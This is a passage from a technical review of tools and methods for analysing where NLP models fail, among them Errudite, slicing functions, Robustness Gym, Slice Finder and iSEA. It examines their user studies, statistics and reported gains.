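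Participants also found the multi-sentence category under-specified, and rated their own queries for it only 2.8. In Seo and colleagues' single example, the question is what set the stage for a computer network's role in a later project. The passage lists several improvements to the network and continues, "All of this set the stage". BiDAF returned that sentence instead of the improvements. The error could be described as a failure to work out what "all of this" refers to, a failure to combine two sentences, or just an answer from the wrong sentence. Only the last is easy to query, with `is_correct_sent(m) == False`, but that query would also catch every wrong-sentence answer that had nothing to do with combining sentences. The sizes of the participants' groups varied even more, relative to their mean, than those of the boundary groups, with a standard deviation of 8.3 percentage points around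 a mean of 13.5.

Wu and colleagues go somewhat too far in attributing the failed replications to an ambiguity inherent in manual grouping, since the participants had only brief labels and one example each. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) describes a project in which people followed a written protocol to sort faulty questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test for language models. For most subjects, agreement on the exact type of fault exceeded 0.6 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Faults in a test are perhaps easier to classify than the reasons for a model's mistakes, but the comparison suggests that careful written definitions can remove much of the ambiguity without a query language.

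### Free exploration

In the exploration task, participants said their hypotheses and observations aloud as they worked. Each reported at least one finding, with an average of 2.1. They rated the importance of their findings 3.7, their confidence that the findings were correct 4.0, and the ease of discovery compared with existing methods 4.9.

Many of the findings began as beliefs the participants already held. One participant suspected that BiDAF often fails when a sentence without the answer shares many words with the question. The participant grouped the questions that met this condition, and the group held about 18% of BiDAF's errors. Wu and colleagues count this as a more formal confirmation of the belief, but the belief is about the error rate within the group, and they report only the group's share of all errors. If the group contains 10% of all questions, its error rate is 58% and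 the suspicion is right, but if it contains 18%, BiDAF does no worse on the group than on average.

The correct predictions also led participants to give up beliefs, including the distractor hypothesis, which they had tested specifically for numbers. This is better evidence for the tool than a confirmation would be, because people who want support for a hunch can find it in a hand-picked sample of errors.

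Two participants noticed that BiDAF did much worse on questions beginning with "why" than on the other main question types, and they worked out what made these questions hard. This is the clearest case of a finding that grew out of the exploration itself, though the participants' own contribution was the explanation. Errudite computes question type in advance, so a program that searched a fixed list of attributes could also have found the group, and Seo and colleagues had already broken down results by question word in 2016.

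### Two explanations for "why" questions

One of the two participants looked at answer length. BiDAF gave long answers to "why" questions, and the correct answer was usually a small part of them, with unnecessary words on both sides. Its answers to "what" questions were much shorter, so he guessed that rephrasing the "why" questions with "what" would shorten the answers. He wrote a rule that replaced "Why" and the following verb with "What is the reason that".

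The rule changed 151 questions. BiDAF's answer became shorter in 46 cases, became longer in 6, and kept the same length in the other 99. The wording of the question therefore affects the length of the answer, but only modestly. F1 improved in 19 cases, and in 13 of those the answer had shrunk to roughly the correct one. At least 27 of the 46 shortened answers didn't gain in F1. Wu and colleagues don't report how many answers got worse, so the net effect on accuracy is unknown. The rule as printed also drops the verb. It turns "Why is Priestley usually given credit" into "What is the reason that Priestley usually given credit", and a more grammatical version might have worked better or worse.

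The other participant started from a single error, on the question "Why is Priestley usually given credit for being first to discover oxygen?" According to the passage, it was "because he published his findings first", but BiDAF answered "priority", a word from later in the same sentence. He was surprised, since "because" seemed an obvious clue. He collected all "why" questions whose passages contained the word and found only 40. In most of them, BiDAF picked an answer that followed "because", and its answers got worse when he deleted the word, so it generally relied on the clue. But deleting it made no difference for the Priestley question. He then proposed that BiDAF had matched words, because the words around "priority" also appeared in the question, and suggested that labelling more examples with "because" might improve accuracy.

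His test of "because" supports a claim about what helps BiDAF, but it didn't test an explanation for the original error. Word matching fits the Priestley question, but he proposed it after seeing that one answer. He could have tested it by rewording the question so that it no longer shared those words with the passage.

Wu and colleagues present the two analyses as complementary and as a reason for users to share results. The two experts started from the same group, with the same tool and model, but neither found the other's explanation. Someone who had seen only one of the analyses would have had little reason to think it was incomplete.

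### How much weight the ratings can bear

The participants' favourable ratings are hard to interpret because the study had no comparison condition. They gave 4.9 for ease by comparing a new tool its makers had just shown them with their memory of other methods. For usefulness, they rated the query language 4.8 and the attribute histograms 4.3, but the query suggestions and rewrite rules only 3.6 each. Wu and colleagues think that rewriting may take longer than one session to learn. The low score for suggestions matters more for finding unsuspected failure groups, because suggestions were the part meant to help people who didn't yet know what to ask.

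The replication task gives a reason to distrust the confidence ratings. Participants were more confident about their boundary groups (4.8) than about their free findings (4.0), yet the boundary groups differed by a factor of more than three, and the one defined by F1 mixed badly trimmed answers with answers from the wrong sentence. If an expert can be sure of a group like that, a rating of 4.0 doesn't establish that a finding was correct or new to the field, that its group was coherent, or that participants had found all the important failure groups. According to the paper's abstract, Errudite lets users perform "high quality and reproducible error analyses with less effort". The study supports "reproducible" in the sense that anyone can rerun a saved query, but nobody independently checked the quality of the findings or measured the effort.

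No later experiment seems to have repeated this study or compared Errudite with another tool on the same errors. The most similar study, in Wu's dissertation, tested Tempura, the template tool for short questions. Eight experienced developers made about five observations each, compared with 2.1 per person with Errudite. But the counts aren't comparable, because the Tempura observations included labelling mistakes and facts about the dataset as well as patterns in a model's errors. They also came from the developers' own reports.

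Self-ratings were still common several years later. In *CLEAR* (2025), which introduced a tool that uses a language model to analyse errors, 12 people rated the tool's usefulness from 1 to 5 and compared it with their current approach. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) describes a more demanding test. The researchers used existing labels in two datasets to identify sizeable groups on which a language model often failed, then checked whether automatic methods could recover those groups, with mixed results. They also found that teaching people about such groups helped them anticipate the model's errors. A similar test on BiDAF, with known failure groups and a second set of experts working without Errudite, could have shown how many of the groups Errudite's users missed.

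## Slicing functions and Robustness Gym: defining groups in code

From 2019, researchers at Stanford defined groups in ordinary program code, which needs no special query language like Errudite's. A slicing function is a short program that takes an example and returns true if the example belongs to a slice and false if it doesn't. This one, in Python, selects NLI examples with a negation word in the hypothesis:

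```python
NEGATIONS = {"no", "not", "never", "nobody", "nothing"}

def negation_in_hypothesis(premise, hypothesis):
    words = hypothesis.lower().split()
    return any(word in NEGATIONS for word in words)
```

The function lowercases the hypothesis, splits it at the spaces and checks whether any of the words is on the list. It returns true for the premise "A man is playing a guitar on a stage" with the hypothesis "The man is not asleep". A loop over the dataset collects the whole slice, and the model's answers on it give the error rate.

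Even with a function this short, the slice only approximates the group the programmer had in mind. The function misses "The man isn't asleep", because "isn't" is not on the list, and "The audience heard nothing.", because the full stop stays attached to the last word. It also wrongly selects "The man is no doubt a musician", where "no" does not negate anything.

### From labelling functions to slicing functions

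The idea grew out of Snorkel, an earlier Stanford project for creating training data without labelling every example by hand. Snorkel's users write labelling functions, short programs that vote for a label. To find married couples in news sentences, for example, a function might vote "married" whenever "husband" appears between two names. These rules are often wrong, so Snorkel estimates how accurate each one is before combining their votes into training labels.

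*Slice-based Learning* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2019) uses the same kind of short, fallible program as a slicing function, which marks examples as members of a slice instead of voting for a label. In one experiment, the researchers used existing labelling functions for married couples as slicing functions, so that rules like the "husband" one picked out sentences on which the model should specialize. F1 rose from 41.9 with Snorkel's method to 42.8, and on a similar task about chemicals and diseases it rose from 56.4 to 57.7.

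Chen and colleagues wanted to train better models, and they define a slice by its importance to an application. A developer writes a slicing function after somebody has found the group. In their main example, a self-driving car fails to detect cyclists at night. The developer notices the failure, traces it to night scenes and cyclists, and writes one function for each. Chen and colleagues report that engineers in industry commonly defined hundreds of slices.

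### How engineers chose the slices

The text experiments used CoLA, where the model decides whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable, and RTE, a small NLI dataset with only two answers, "entails" and "does not entail". For both, Chen and colleagues took most of their slices from challenge tasks that another team had built to test how well models understand function words such as "where", "but" and "after". They also added slices for length, such as premises of more than 100 words, because they found in their own error analysis of RTE that key information was harder to find in longer premises.

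They left out several candidates because the datasets had too few examples of them, including "why" and "how" in CoLA and expressions of place, such as "to the left of", in RTE. This makes sense for training, since a network can't learn much from a handful of sentences, but it excludes the rare groups that someone reading a sample of errors by hand is also likely to miss.

Chen and colleagues print the functions, and many are cruder than their names suggest. Several search for a string of letters anywhere in the text, so they also match parts of longer words.

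| Intended slice | What the function looks for | What it also selects |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences with the conjunction "or" | The letters "or" | "for", "word", "more" |
| Sentences with the conjunction "and" | The letters "and" | "hand", "standing" |
| Questions with "where" | The letters "where" | "the house where he was born", "nowhere" |
| Pairs with "all", "some" or "none" | Any of those strings | "small", "handsome" |

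The negation function for RTE has the opposite fault. As printed, it checks each letter of the text against a list of whole words such as "not" and "never". No single letter is on the list, so the function can't select anything. Chen and colleagues report a result for the negation slice, so they presumably ran a different version. Anyone who borrows a slicing function should count the examples it selects and read a few to check that they match its name.

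### Why training tolerated noisy functions

Chen and colleagues expected slicing functions to be noisy and designed the training to account for this. BERT turns each example into a representation, and the network has two small components for each slice. An indicator learns to predict, from the representation, whether the slicing function would select the example. An expert learns the original task from only the slice's examples. Another expert learns from all the examples.

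The network then takes a weighted average of the experts' versions of the representation and uses it to classify the example. The weights are softmax(*q* + |*p*|), where *q* is the indicator's score for a slice and |*p*| measures how strongly that slice's expert favours one answer over the other. (Softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1.) An expert therefore has the most influence when the example seems to belong to its slice and the expert is confident.

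A mistaken slicing function does limited damage in this design because every expert still learns from the dataset's own labels. A wrongly selected example only gives one expert irrelevant training data. The indicator also filters out some of the noise. If a function selects a few examples at random, they share nothing in the representation that the indicator could learn, so it gives them low scores. Chen and colleagues observed this on artificial data with 40% noise. At 80%, the indicator gave all examples about the same score, which largely removed the function's effect.

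The filter probably works less well on the mistakes in the table. A function that selects "for" and "word" along with "or" follows a regular pattern, which BERT can learn even if it's the wrong one.

The results below are averages over five training runs. CoLA scores are Matthews correlations times 100, so guessing scores about 0. RTE scores are F1. Slice gains are improvements over ordinary BERT.

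| Method | CoLA, overall | CoLA, average slice gain | CoLA, largest slice gain | RTE, overall | RTE, average slice gain | RTE, largest slice gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 57.8 | – | – | 67.0 | – | – |
| Shared network, slices weighted by manual tuning | 57.9 | +0.4 | +6.3 | 69.4 | +4.2 | +10.7 |
| A separate network for each slice | 57.2 | +1.3 | +20.0 | 69.2 | +3.9 | +10.9 |
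| Slice-based learning | 58.3 | +2.5 | +19.0 | 69.5 | +4.6 | +10.9 |

The overall gain of 0.5 on CoLA is smaller than the standard deviation of 1.3 between runs of ordinary BERT. The gain of 2.5 on RTE is more convincing, although manual tuning did almost as well. In the abstract, Chen and colleagues claim gains of up to 4.6 F1 "overall", but in the results 4.6 is the average gain per slice on RTE. The largest gains are weak evidence because the RTE test set had only about 275 pairs. A slice with a tenth of those pairs has 27 or 28, so one changed answer moves its accuracy by almost four points. Chen and colleagues also submitted a larger BERT to SuperGLUE, a collection of language tasks with hidden test answers, and the total score rose by 2.7 points.

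Slicing functions could therefore help repair a model on groups that people had already identified, at least on RTE and SuperGLUE. This does not show that they can help people find out where a model fails.

### What noise does to a measured error rate

In diagnosis, the slice's error rate is itself the result, and no indicator stands between a noisy function and the number. Suppose a model gets 40% of the examples in some group wrong and 10% of all others. If only half of the examples that a function selects really belong to the group, the measured error rate is

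0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25%.

The measured rate falls steadily towards the ordinary one as the function gets worse.

| Selected examples that truly belong to the group | Measured error rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 40% |
| 75% | 32.5% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 25% | 17.5% |
| 10% | 13% |

In the last row, a serious weakness looks like a minor fluctuation. Noise also makes the weakness harder to detect statistically. At 50% precision, the gap between the slice and other examples shrinks from 30 points to 15. The number of examples needed to detect a gap grows roughly with the inverse square of its size, so the slice has to be about four times as large. Noise also distorts the support, since a function that finds all 100 members of a group along with 100 other examples makes the group look twice as common as it is.

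A function can also miss members of the group. If it misses them at random, the slice is smaller but its error rate stays about right, but usually the misses follow a pattern. A function that detects sarcasm by the phrase "yeah, right" finds only obvious sarcasm, and a classifier may well handle those reviews better than other sarcastic reviews.

Someone who reads a sample from the slice can estimate what fraction of its examples truly belong and correct the measured error rate. If half belong and the measured rate is 25%, the true group's rate is (25% − 0.5 × 10%) ÷ 0.5 = 40%. This correction assumes that the wrongly selected examples have the ordinary error rate of 10%. That assumption is unreliable for the "or" function, because long sentences are more likely than short ones to contain those two letters. The function partly selects for length, so a high error rate on its slice might have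 nothing to do with conjunctions.

### Robustness Gym step by step

Robustness Gym brought slicing into a general library for testing language models. Goel and colleagues, at Stanford, the University of North Carolina and the software company Salesforce, released it in 2021. They argued that researchers had to combine several incompatible tools to test a model and rarely shared the results. Of 3,301 models on the public Hugging Face site in September 2020, only 197 (6%) came with any information about their evaluation.

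A test with the library takes four steps:

1. A cached operation computes attributes of every example and stores them next to it. Running spaCy once, for instance, provides tokens and entity types for all later tests.
2. A slice builder uses the text and the stored attributes to make slices. `HasPhrase(['her', 'she'])`, applied to the hypotheses of SNLI, collects those with female pronouns. A user with a newer idea writes a scoring function, such as the difference in length between premise and hypothesis, and asks for the top 10%.
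3. A test bench stores a collection of slices under a version number, along with the source of each slice and the operations that produced it. Another person can then run the same tests on another model.
4. A report lists the model's accuracy and F1 on each slice, the slice's size, and how often each label occurs among the correct answers and the predictions.

According to Robustness Gym's documentation, a slice builder also returns a table with a row for each example and a column for each slice, where an entry is 1 if the example belongs to the slice. Users can check the table to see how much two slices overlap, which matters when both have a high error rate.

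The library supports four kinds of evaluation, which Goel and colleagues illustrate with film reviews.

| Kind | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subpopulation | Selects examples from an existing dataset | Reviews of fewer than 50 words |
| Transformation | Changes examples by a fixed procedure | Replacing words with synonyms |
| Attack | Changes examples so as to make the model fail | Adding "aabbccaa" to the end of a review |
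| Evaluation set | Uses other examples, collected or newly written | Reviews in the style of a newspaper columnist |

Goel and colleagues use "slice" for the result of any of the four methods: subpopulations, transformations, attacks and evaluation sets. Only a subpopulation is part of the original dataset, so only it can reveal a failure group among the texts the model was already getting wrong. Transformations measure how sensitive the model is to a change, and evaluation sets measure how well it handles different data. Accuracy under attack is typically low because attacks are designed to find the model's weaknesses.

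### The SNLI report for BERT

The conference version of the paper includes a full report for BERT on SNLI. The example counts are rounded for the larger rows.

| Kind | Test | Examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation set | SNLI, unchanged | 9,840 | 90.9% |
| Subpopulation | High word overlap between premise and hypothesis | 1,980 | 92.7% |
| Subpopulation | Low word overlap | 2,040 | 90.5% |
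| Subpopulation | Similar sentence structure | 1,990 | 93.2% |
| Subpopulation | Dissimilar sentence structure | 2,100 | 90.2% |
| Subpopulation | Possessive preposition in the hypothesis | 585 | 90.9% |
| Subpopulation | Quantifier in the hypothesis | 170 | 88.2% |
| Subpopulation | Preposition of time in the hypothesis | 106 | 87.7% |
| Subpopulation | Negation in the hypothesis | 109 | 90.8% |
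| Subpopulation | Negation in the premise | 39 | 79.5% |
| Attack | BAE, which uses BERT to choose replacement words | 2,920 | 80.3% |
| Transformation | Small random edits to words | 9,840 | 82.3% |
| Transformation | Synonyms | 9,840 | 75.4% |
| Transformation | Typing errors | 9,140 | 65.8% |

BERT's accuracy on eight of the nine subpopulations is within about three points of its overall accuracy. The exception is negation in the premise, where it got 8 of 39 examples wrong. At its average error rate, it would get between 3 and 4 wrong, and the probability of 8 or more errors by chance is about 2%. If the nine subpopulations are independent, the probability that at least one would have a result this bad by chance is about 18%. BERT may have a real weakness on premises with negation, but 39 examples are too few to tell.

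The results for word overlap and negation in the hypothesis are more surprising. Naik and colleagues had found both among the main causes of errors in an earlier NLI model, yet BERT was slightly better than average on pairs with high overlap and no worse than average on negated hypotheses. One possible reason is that BERT was a stronger model. Another, suggested by the label counts in Goel and colleagues' report, is that a shortcut often gives the right answer in SNLI. Of the examples with negated hypotheses, 61% were contradictions, so a model that treats "not" as a sign of contradiction would label most of them correctly. Similarly, 52% of the high-overlap pairs were entailments, compared with about a third of the whole dataset.

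The shortcut would fail on the remaining examples, and the counts for negation suggest that it did. About 17% of the 109 examples (18 or 19) were neutral, but BERT predicted "neutral" for only about 14, so it must have misclassified at least 4 neutral examples, an error rate above 20%. Neutral pairs may be harder anyway, and the numbers are tiny. Still, the average over a slice can hide a group of failures within it, and a user would find this one only by writing a function that requires both a negation and the label "neutral".

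The transformations caused the largest drops in accuracy. Typing errors lowered it by 25 points, and BERT predicted "contradiction" for 44% of the pairs, although only a third were contradictions. This is a clear weakness, but it is little help in locating the original errors. Some of the edits may also have changed the correct answer. For example, a dictionary might list "phase" as a synonym for "stage", but swapping the words in a sentence about a man playing a guitar on a stage makes it nonsensical, so the original label may no longer apply.

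These figures are for the 2018 version of BERT. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) criticizes researchers for neglecting stronger baselines, even though they could by then fine-tune larger and better-trained models on a single GPU. It argues that this neglect left it unclear how robust the field's models had become.

### Three hours with a sentiment team

Goel and colleagues tried Robustness Gym on a commercial sentiment classifier at Salesforce, in a three-hour video session with one member of the team that had built the classifier. Because guiding a new user remotely was difficult, one of the researchers shared their screen and ran every test. The classifier team supplied its evaluation data and a way to obtain the model's predictions, and the tests ran on an ordinary laptop.

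| What they wanted to know | What they tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model do worse on texts that mention identity groups? | Texts with any of nine identity words | No drop |
| Does it do worse on some topics? | Texts with topic words | Up to 18% worse |
| Is it sensitive to typing errors and paraphrase? | Four transformations | 6% worse |
| Does it work on other data? | One public sentiment dataset | 5% worse |

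The team was mainly concerned about bias against identity groups and had examined it before the session. The tests found no problem there. The topics came up in conversation afterwards, and this part of the session came closest to finding a group that nobody had suspected. The participants guessed that topic might matter, but they didn't have to guess which one, because they could search through a list of topic words much as they would search over fixed attributes.

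They tested 172 subpopulations and found that performance "degraded significantly" on 12. Goel and colleagues don't give a statistical test or a threshold for "significantly". They also don't name the topics, give the sizes of the slices, or say whether 18% means percentage points or a fraction of the original score. The number of subpopulations is uncertain too, because the introduction describes the 172 as slices from three kinds of evaluation, while the account of the session calls them all subpopulations.

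The team member rated the library 5 out of 5 for ease of use after watching an expert operate it, and also rated their likelihood of adopting it 5 out of 5. They gave attacks 5 out of 5 for usefulness, although the account of the session lists no attack.

### How many findings chance would produce

Testing many slices produces false alarms. Imagine that the Salesforce model was equally accurate on every kind of text, and that someone tested each of the 172 subpopulations for a drop in accuracy at the 5% level. By the meaning of that level, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the expected number is

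172 × 0.05 = 8.6.

If the tests were independent, 12 or more would come out significant by chance about 15% of the time. Slices that share many texts aren't independent, which makes the number of false alarms vary more. A count of 12 out of 172 is therefore weak evidence that the model had any failure groups.

The size of the drops could be much better evidence, but only if the sizes of the slices are also known. Suppose a model has 90% accuracy overall and 72% on one slice, a drop of 18 points. If the slice has 25 texts, the model got 7 wrong, where 2 or 3 would be normal. A result that bad occurs by chance in about 1 slice in 100, so 172 slices of this size would produce one or two. If the slice has 100 texts, the probability of such a drop by chance is below one in a million.

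One remedy is a stricter threshold. Dividing 5% by 172 gives about 0.03% per test, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5% but misses groups that are real but small. The other is to search one half of the data and then measure the 12 worst slices again on the other half. If none of them were real, only about 0.6 on average would pass a second test at the 5% level. The second measurement would also give a fairer estimate of each drop, because the worst slices in any search rank so low partly through bad luck.

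### What a ready-made list could and could not supply

Robustness Gym let people test a model without a hypothesis of their own. Goel and colleagues describe a beginner who selects SNLI, BERT and the standard report for NLI, and receives the results after a few clicks. Someone still had to think of each slice, but the user could rely on slices that others had devised. Goel and colleagues took each test in the SNLI report from an earlier paper, which they cite. The tests for prepositions and quantifiers, for example, come from Chen and colleagues.

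Such a list helps with weaknesses that other researchers have already noticed in other models, but it leaves out any they overlooked. Goel and colleagues ran into a version of this problem on named entity linking, the task of deciding which Wikipedia entry a name refers to. A system called Bootleg gave the steadiest results across their slices, but they had taken the slices from Bootleg's developers, and they acknowledge that this may partly explain its success.

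The library offered limited help in choosing tests. The first version of the paper advises users to consider their task, goals, resources and previous tests, and to start with broad slices before narrowing down. The conference version omits this advice. Neither version describes a way to propose slices that nobody has written.

Some groups are also hard to define in code, even when someone suspects them. Hazy Research's *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino* (2022), a post from the Stanford group behind much of this work, calls many slices "hidden" because no metadata marks them and a program can't easily extract them from the raw input. The post is mainly about images, where even "vintage car" needs a detector. In text, every word can be searched, so functions for length, negation or female pronouns take only a few lines. Sarcasm is harder to capture, and in their overview of possible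 slice builders, Goel and colleagues call for humans to identify the examples.

Even when the library could compute the attributes, a person had to choose which ones to combine. The SNLI data included labels for all 109 negated hypotheses, but the report gave a single accuracy for the whole slice, which hid the accuracy on neutral examples until someone thought to separate them.

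## Searching for words and rules that predict errors

A program can choose which attributes to combine by predicting the model's mistakes. It labels each example "wrong" if the model misclassified it and "right" otherwise, then searches for attributes that predict this label. Researchers searched for rules that a person could read, because a second neural network might predict the errors well without showing what they have in common.

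*Label-Descriptive Patterns and Their Application to Characterizing Classification Errors* (Hedderich, Fischer and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the idea with five questions about pictures. A model gets three wrong: "How many ducks are in the picture?", "What are the ducks eating?" and "How many roosters are in the puddle?" It gets "Do you see ducks in the puddle?" and "Are there many ducks playing?" right. The word "ducks" occurs in two of the wrong questions and both of the right ones, so it explains little. "How" and "many" occur together in two of the wrong questions and neither of the right ones, which suggests that the model has trouble counting. A search for such word combinations can find this pattern even if nobody suspected a problem with counting beforehand.

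### Slice Finder on tables

Slice Finder, an early program of this kind, searched tables. Chung, Kraska and colleagues tested it in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) on a model that predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The table had 30,000 rows, one per person, and 15 columns, such as sex and education.

A slice in this system is one column value, such as "education = Bachelors", or several joined by "and". For each slice, the program compares the average loss inside it with the average loss on all other rows:

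effect size = (average loss inside − average loss outside) ÷ √((variance inside + variance outside) ÷ 2)

An effect size of 1 means the averages differ by about one standard deviation. The user sets a minimum, such as 0.4, and the program searches for slices that reach it and pass a significance test. It gives priority to slices with few conditions and, among those, to large ones.

Chung and colleagues offer two ways to search. The first trains a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the rows by whichever yes-or-no question best separates the model's errors from its correct predictions. Each branch of the tree is a slice. The branches can't overlap, and every branch inherits the conditions above it, so the descriptions soon become long. One slice from the census tree contained seven unmarried people with a capital gain between 7,298 and 8,614 and fewer than 13 points on an education scale.

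The second is a lattice search, which tests each column value on its own, then adds a second condition to the slices that didn't qualify, then a third. It doesn't divide qualifying slices further, because the parts would be smaller and take longer to describe. Slices can overlap. In the census data, the first three were married people (14,065 rows, effect size 0.58), husbands (12,463 rows, 0.52) and wives (1,406 rows, 0.46). The husbands and wives together were nearly the same people as the married slice, so the search had reported one group as three slices. When Chung and colleagues planted errors in random slices by flipping half of the labels, lattice search recovered the slices more accurately than the tree did, and clustering did much worse than either.

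Testing this many slices produces chance findings, which Slice Finder limits with a procedure called α-investing. The procedure starts with a budget for false alarms, such as 0.05, and risks some of it on each significance test. A significant result adds to the budget, while a nonsignificant one removes the amount risked. This keeps the expected number of false discoveries below 5% of the expected number of discoveries, even if the number of tests isn't known in advance. Slice Finder risks its whole budget on each test, so an early failure can leave nothing for later ones. It therefore starts with the simplest and largest slices, where a real difference is easiest to confirm.

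### Turning text into columns

Slice Finder could search the census data because the dataset already described each person in 15 columns. The other real dataset, on credit card fraud, had 29 columns. A film review is a single string. If a developer put the whole string into one column, almost every row would have a different value. Slice Finder keeps only the most frequent values of such a column and groups the rest under "other values", so nearly all the reviews would end up in that group.

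A developer can create columns by recording, for every word in the vocabulary, whether the text contains it. But a vocabulary of 10,000 words then gives

10,000 × 9,999 ÷ 2 = 49,995,000

pairs of words, and about 167 billion combinations of three. When Hedderich and colleagues tried Slice Finder on their own data, it didn't finish a single run within 12 hours.

### How iSEA selects its rules

*iSEA*, by Yuan, Vig and Rajani, adapted the search to text in 2022 by discarding most of the words before combining any. The program works in six steps:

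1. It marks each text as wrong or right, according to the model's prediction.
2. It records which words, two-word phrases and three-word phrases each text contains. It also computes a few general attributes, such as length or the word overlap between premise and hypothesis. It calls the lowest tenth of values "low" and the highest tenth "high".
3. It trains a random forest to predict the errors and keeps only the words and phrases that the forest used.
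4. It computes the model's error rate for each remaining attribute alone and in combination. The paper's account of the algorithm allows combinations of two or three attributes, but its design principles limit a rule to two.
5. It keeps rules with an error rate above that of the whole test set and a support of at least 5%.
6. It calculates a p-value for each rule and a 95% confidence interval for its error rate.

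A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each trained on a different random part of the data. iSEA limits its trees to a depth of three, so each tree applies at most three tests to any one text and contains at most seven tests in all. A forest of 100 trees can therefore use at most 700 different words, and in practice fewer than 500 usually remained. Ten thousand words form about 50 million pairs, but 500 words form only 124,750, and an ordinary computer can check them all.

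The filter can lose rules as well as words. Suppose a sentiment model fails on reviews that contain both "not" and "bad" but does well on reviews that contain only one of them. Neither word predicts errors by itself, so a shallow tree is unlikely to split on either one, and the search may never test the pair.

The support threshold excludes far more. Few words apart from the most common occur in at least 5% of texts, and a pair of words can't occur more often than the rarer of the two. A 5% threshold would have ruled out the questions with an adjective after "how many" (0.6%) and the NLI pairs with a negation in the hypothesis (1.1%). A group's size is a poor guide to its importance. If a model gets 20% of all texts wrong, a group with 4.9% support on which it always fails contains almost a quarter of its errors, and iSEA would hide that group at this setting.

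In return, the threshold prevents many chance findings, because error rates fluctuate less in large groups. Yuan and colleagues describe no further correction for the number of rules tested. The p-values are also too low because the forest selects words associated with errors in the test set, and the significance test then uses the same test set. Testing the rules on new texts would have avoided this bias.

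### What the "island" rule gathered

Yuan and colleagues demonstrate the program in two scenarios with real models and data but invented users. In the first, a developer called Alice has trained DistilBERT for NLI on the government texts in MultiNLI. She wants to know why the model reaches 80% accuracy on government texts but only 72% on travel texts.

The rule "contains *island*" tops iSEA's list of words. Only 15 training examples contain the word, so unfamiliar vocabulary seems a likely explanation for the errors. Alice reads the misclassified examples and finds that getting one right requires knowing that a botanical estate has many flowers, and another that Milos is not in Africa. A third requires connecting a financial centre with banks, which has nothing to do with islands. "Financial" occurs more than 1,000 times in the training data, so Alice concludes that the model failed to learn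 something it had plenty of opportunity to learn.

The rule helped her find errors worth reading, but the word "island" didn't explain them, and replacing it with "region" probably wouldn't correct any of the three. Her conclusion about "financial" is also weaker than it looks, because a thousand sentences with the word may include very few that connect financial centres with banks.

### SHAP values and the "isis" rule

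In the second scenario, a word is more plausibly the cause of the errors. Bob, a product manager, examines a public model that classifies the sentiment of tweets, and one of iSEA's rules is "contains *isis*". The training tweets date from 2013 to 2016 and the test tweets from 2017. Few training tweets mention ISIS, but the model seems to have learned from them that the name signals negative sentiment. Some test tweets only report news about the group, so their correct label is neutral.

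iSEA supports this reading with SHAP values, which divide a model's output for one text among its words. A word's SHAP value is the average change in the output when the word joins the others, taken over all the orders in which the words could be added. The following probabilities are invented:

| Words shown to the model | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.2 |
| "isis" | 0.7 |
| "update" | 0.1 |
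| "isis update" | 0.5 |

Adding "isis" first raises the probability by 0.5, and adding it after "update" raises it by 0.4, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.45. The SHAP value for "update" is −0.15. The two values add up to 0.3, the full rise in probability from 0.2 to 0.5.

For a group of texts, iSEA counts how often each word has a positive value and a negative value for a given label. It includes only the three most influential words of each text. In Bob's group, "isis" raised the probability of "negative" and lowered that of "positive". A rule alone couldn't have shown this, because the error rate among tweets with "isis" could be high even if the word had no effect on the model's predictions.

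But a word can influence predictions without causing errors. Many tweets about ISIS really are negative, and for those the same push leads to the correct answer. iSEA's chart combines the texts that the model got right with those it got wrong. It also counts only the direction of each push, so it can't show whether "isis" decided the outcome. The model might label a neutral report that an air strike had killed an ISIS leader as negative because of "killed". Bob could test whether "isis" caused the errors by replacing it with a less charged name in the misclassified tweets and running the model again, as Errudite's users did with their suspected causes. Yuan and colleagues report no such test.

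SHAP values can also vary widely from one sentence to the next. In *ExSum*, Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022) studied them in a sentiment model based on RoBERTa, a later version of BERT with more training. In one sentence, "memorable" had a value of 0.48. Among words even more positive than "memorable", such as "flawless", only 3.1% had values of at least 0.48. To cover 90% of these words, the range of values had to start just below zero. Counting over a whole group, as iSEA does, keeps Bob from generalizing from a single tweet, but the counts don't show how large the values are.

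Researchers disagreed about whether such explanations could reveal a misleading association that nobody suspected. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) suggests they may not, and *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responds that some kinds may. Bob's task was easier because the rule search had already identified the word to check.

The evidence from real users is three 45-minute interviews with research engineers from a software company who specialized in language processing. They analysed the tweet model after a tutorial. Two named the list of rules among the most useful features, and two noticed possible labelling mistakes in some groups. The engineers spent most of their time reading individual tweets and their SHAP values. One found some rules hard to interpret, such as those about prepositions. Nobody did the same analysis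 without the tool for comparison, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that such a small sample limits how far the findings generalize.

### Rules with wider attributes

In *Towards Automated Error Analysis*, Gao, Singh and Mooney (2022) let rules refer to categories of words. They looked up each noun and verb in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning, and added as many as four levels of broader terms. A question about a bird also counts as a question about chordates, the group that includes all animals with a backbone.

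They analysed ViLBERT, which answers questions about pictures, and a RoBERTa model for CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. For the pictures, they added attributes for detected objects and for words in automatic captions. Their program selects the 100 attributes most strongly associated with errors and learns rules from them. It then removes the errors that these rules cover and starts again, up to 50 times. It keeps a rule only if at least 60% of the examples the rule selects are errors, both in the data used to learn it and in a separate tenth of the data held out for checking. iSEA had no such check on separate examples.

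The program produced 404 rules for ViLBERT, which covered 14.1% of its errors, and 81 rules for RoBERTa, which covered 60.8%. Some of them were:

| Model | Rule | Error rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViLBERT | A "what" question contains "letter" | 82.7% | 0.40% |
| ViLBERT | A "what time" question goes with a picture of a clock | 90.7% | 1.73% |
| ViLBERT | A "where is the" question names an edible fruit | 80% | 0.03% |
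| RoBERTa | An answer names an American state | 70% | 4.24% |
| RoBERTa | An answer contains "kitchen" | 100% | 1.41% |
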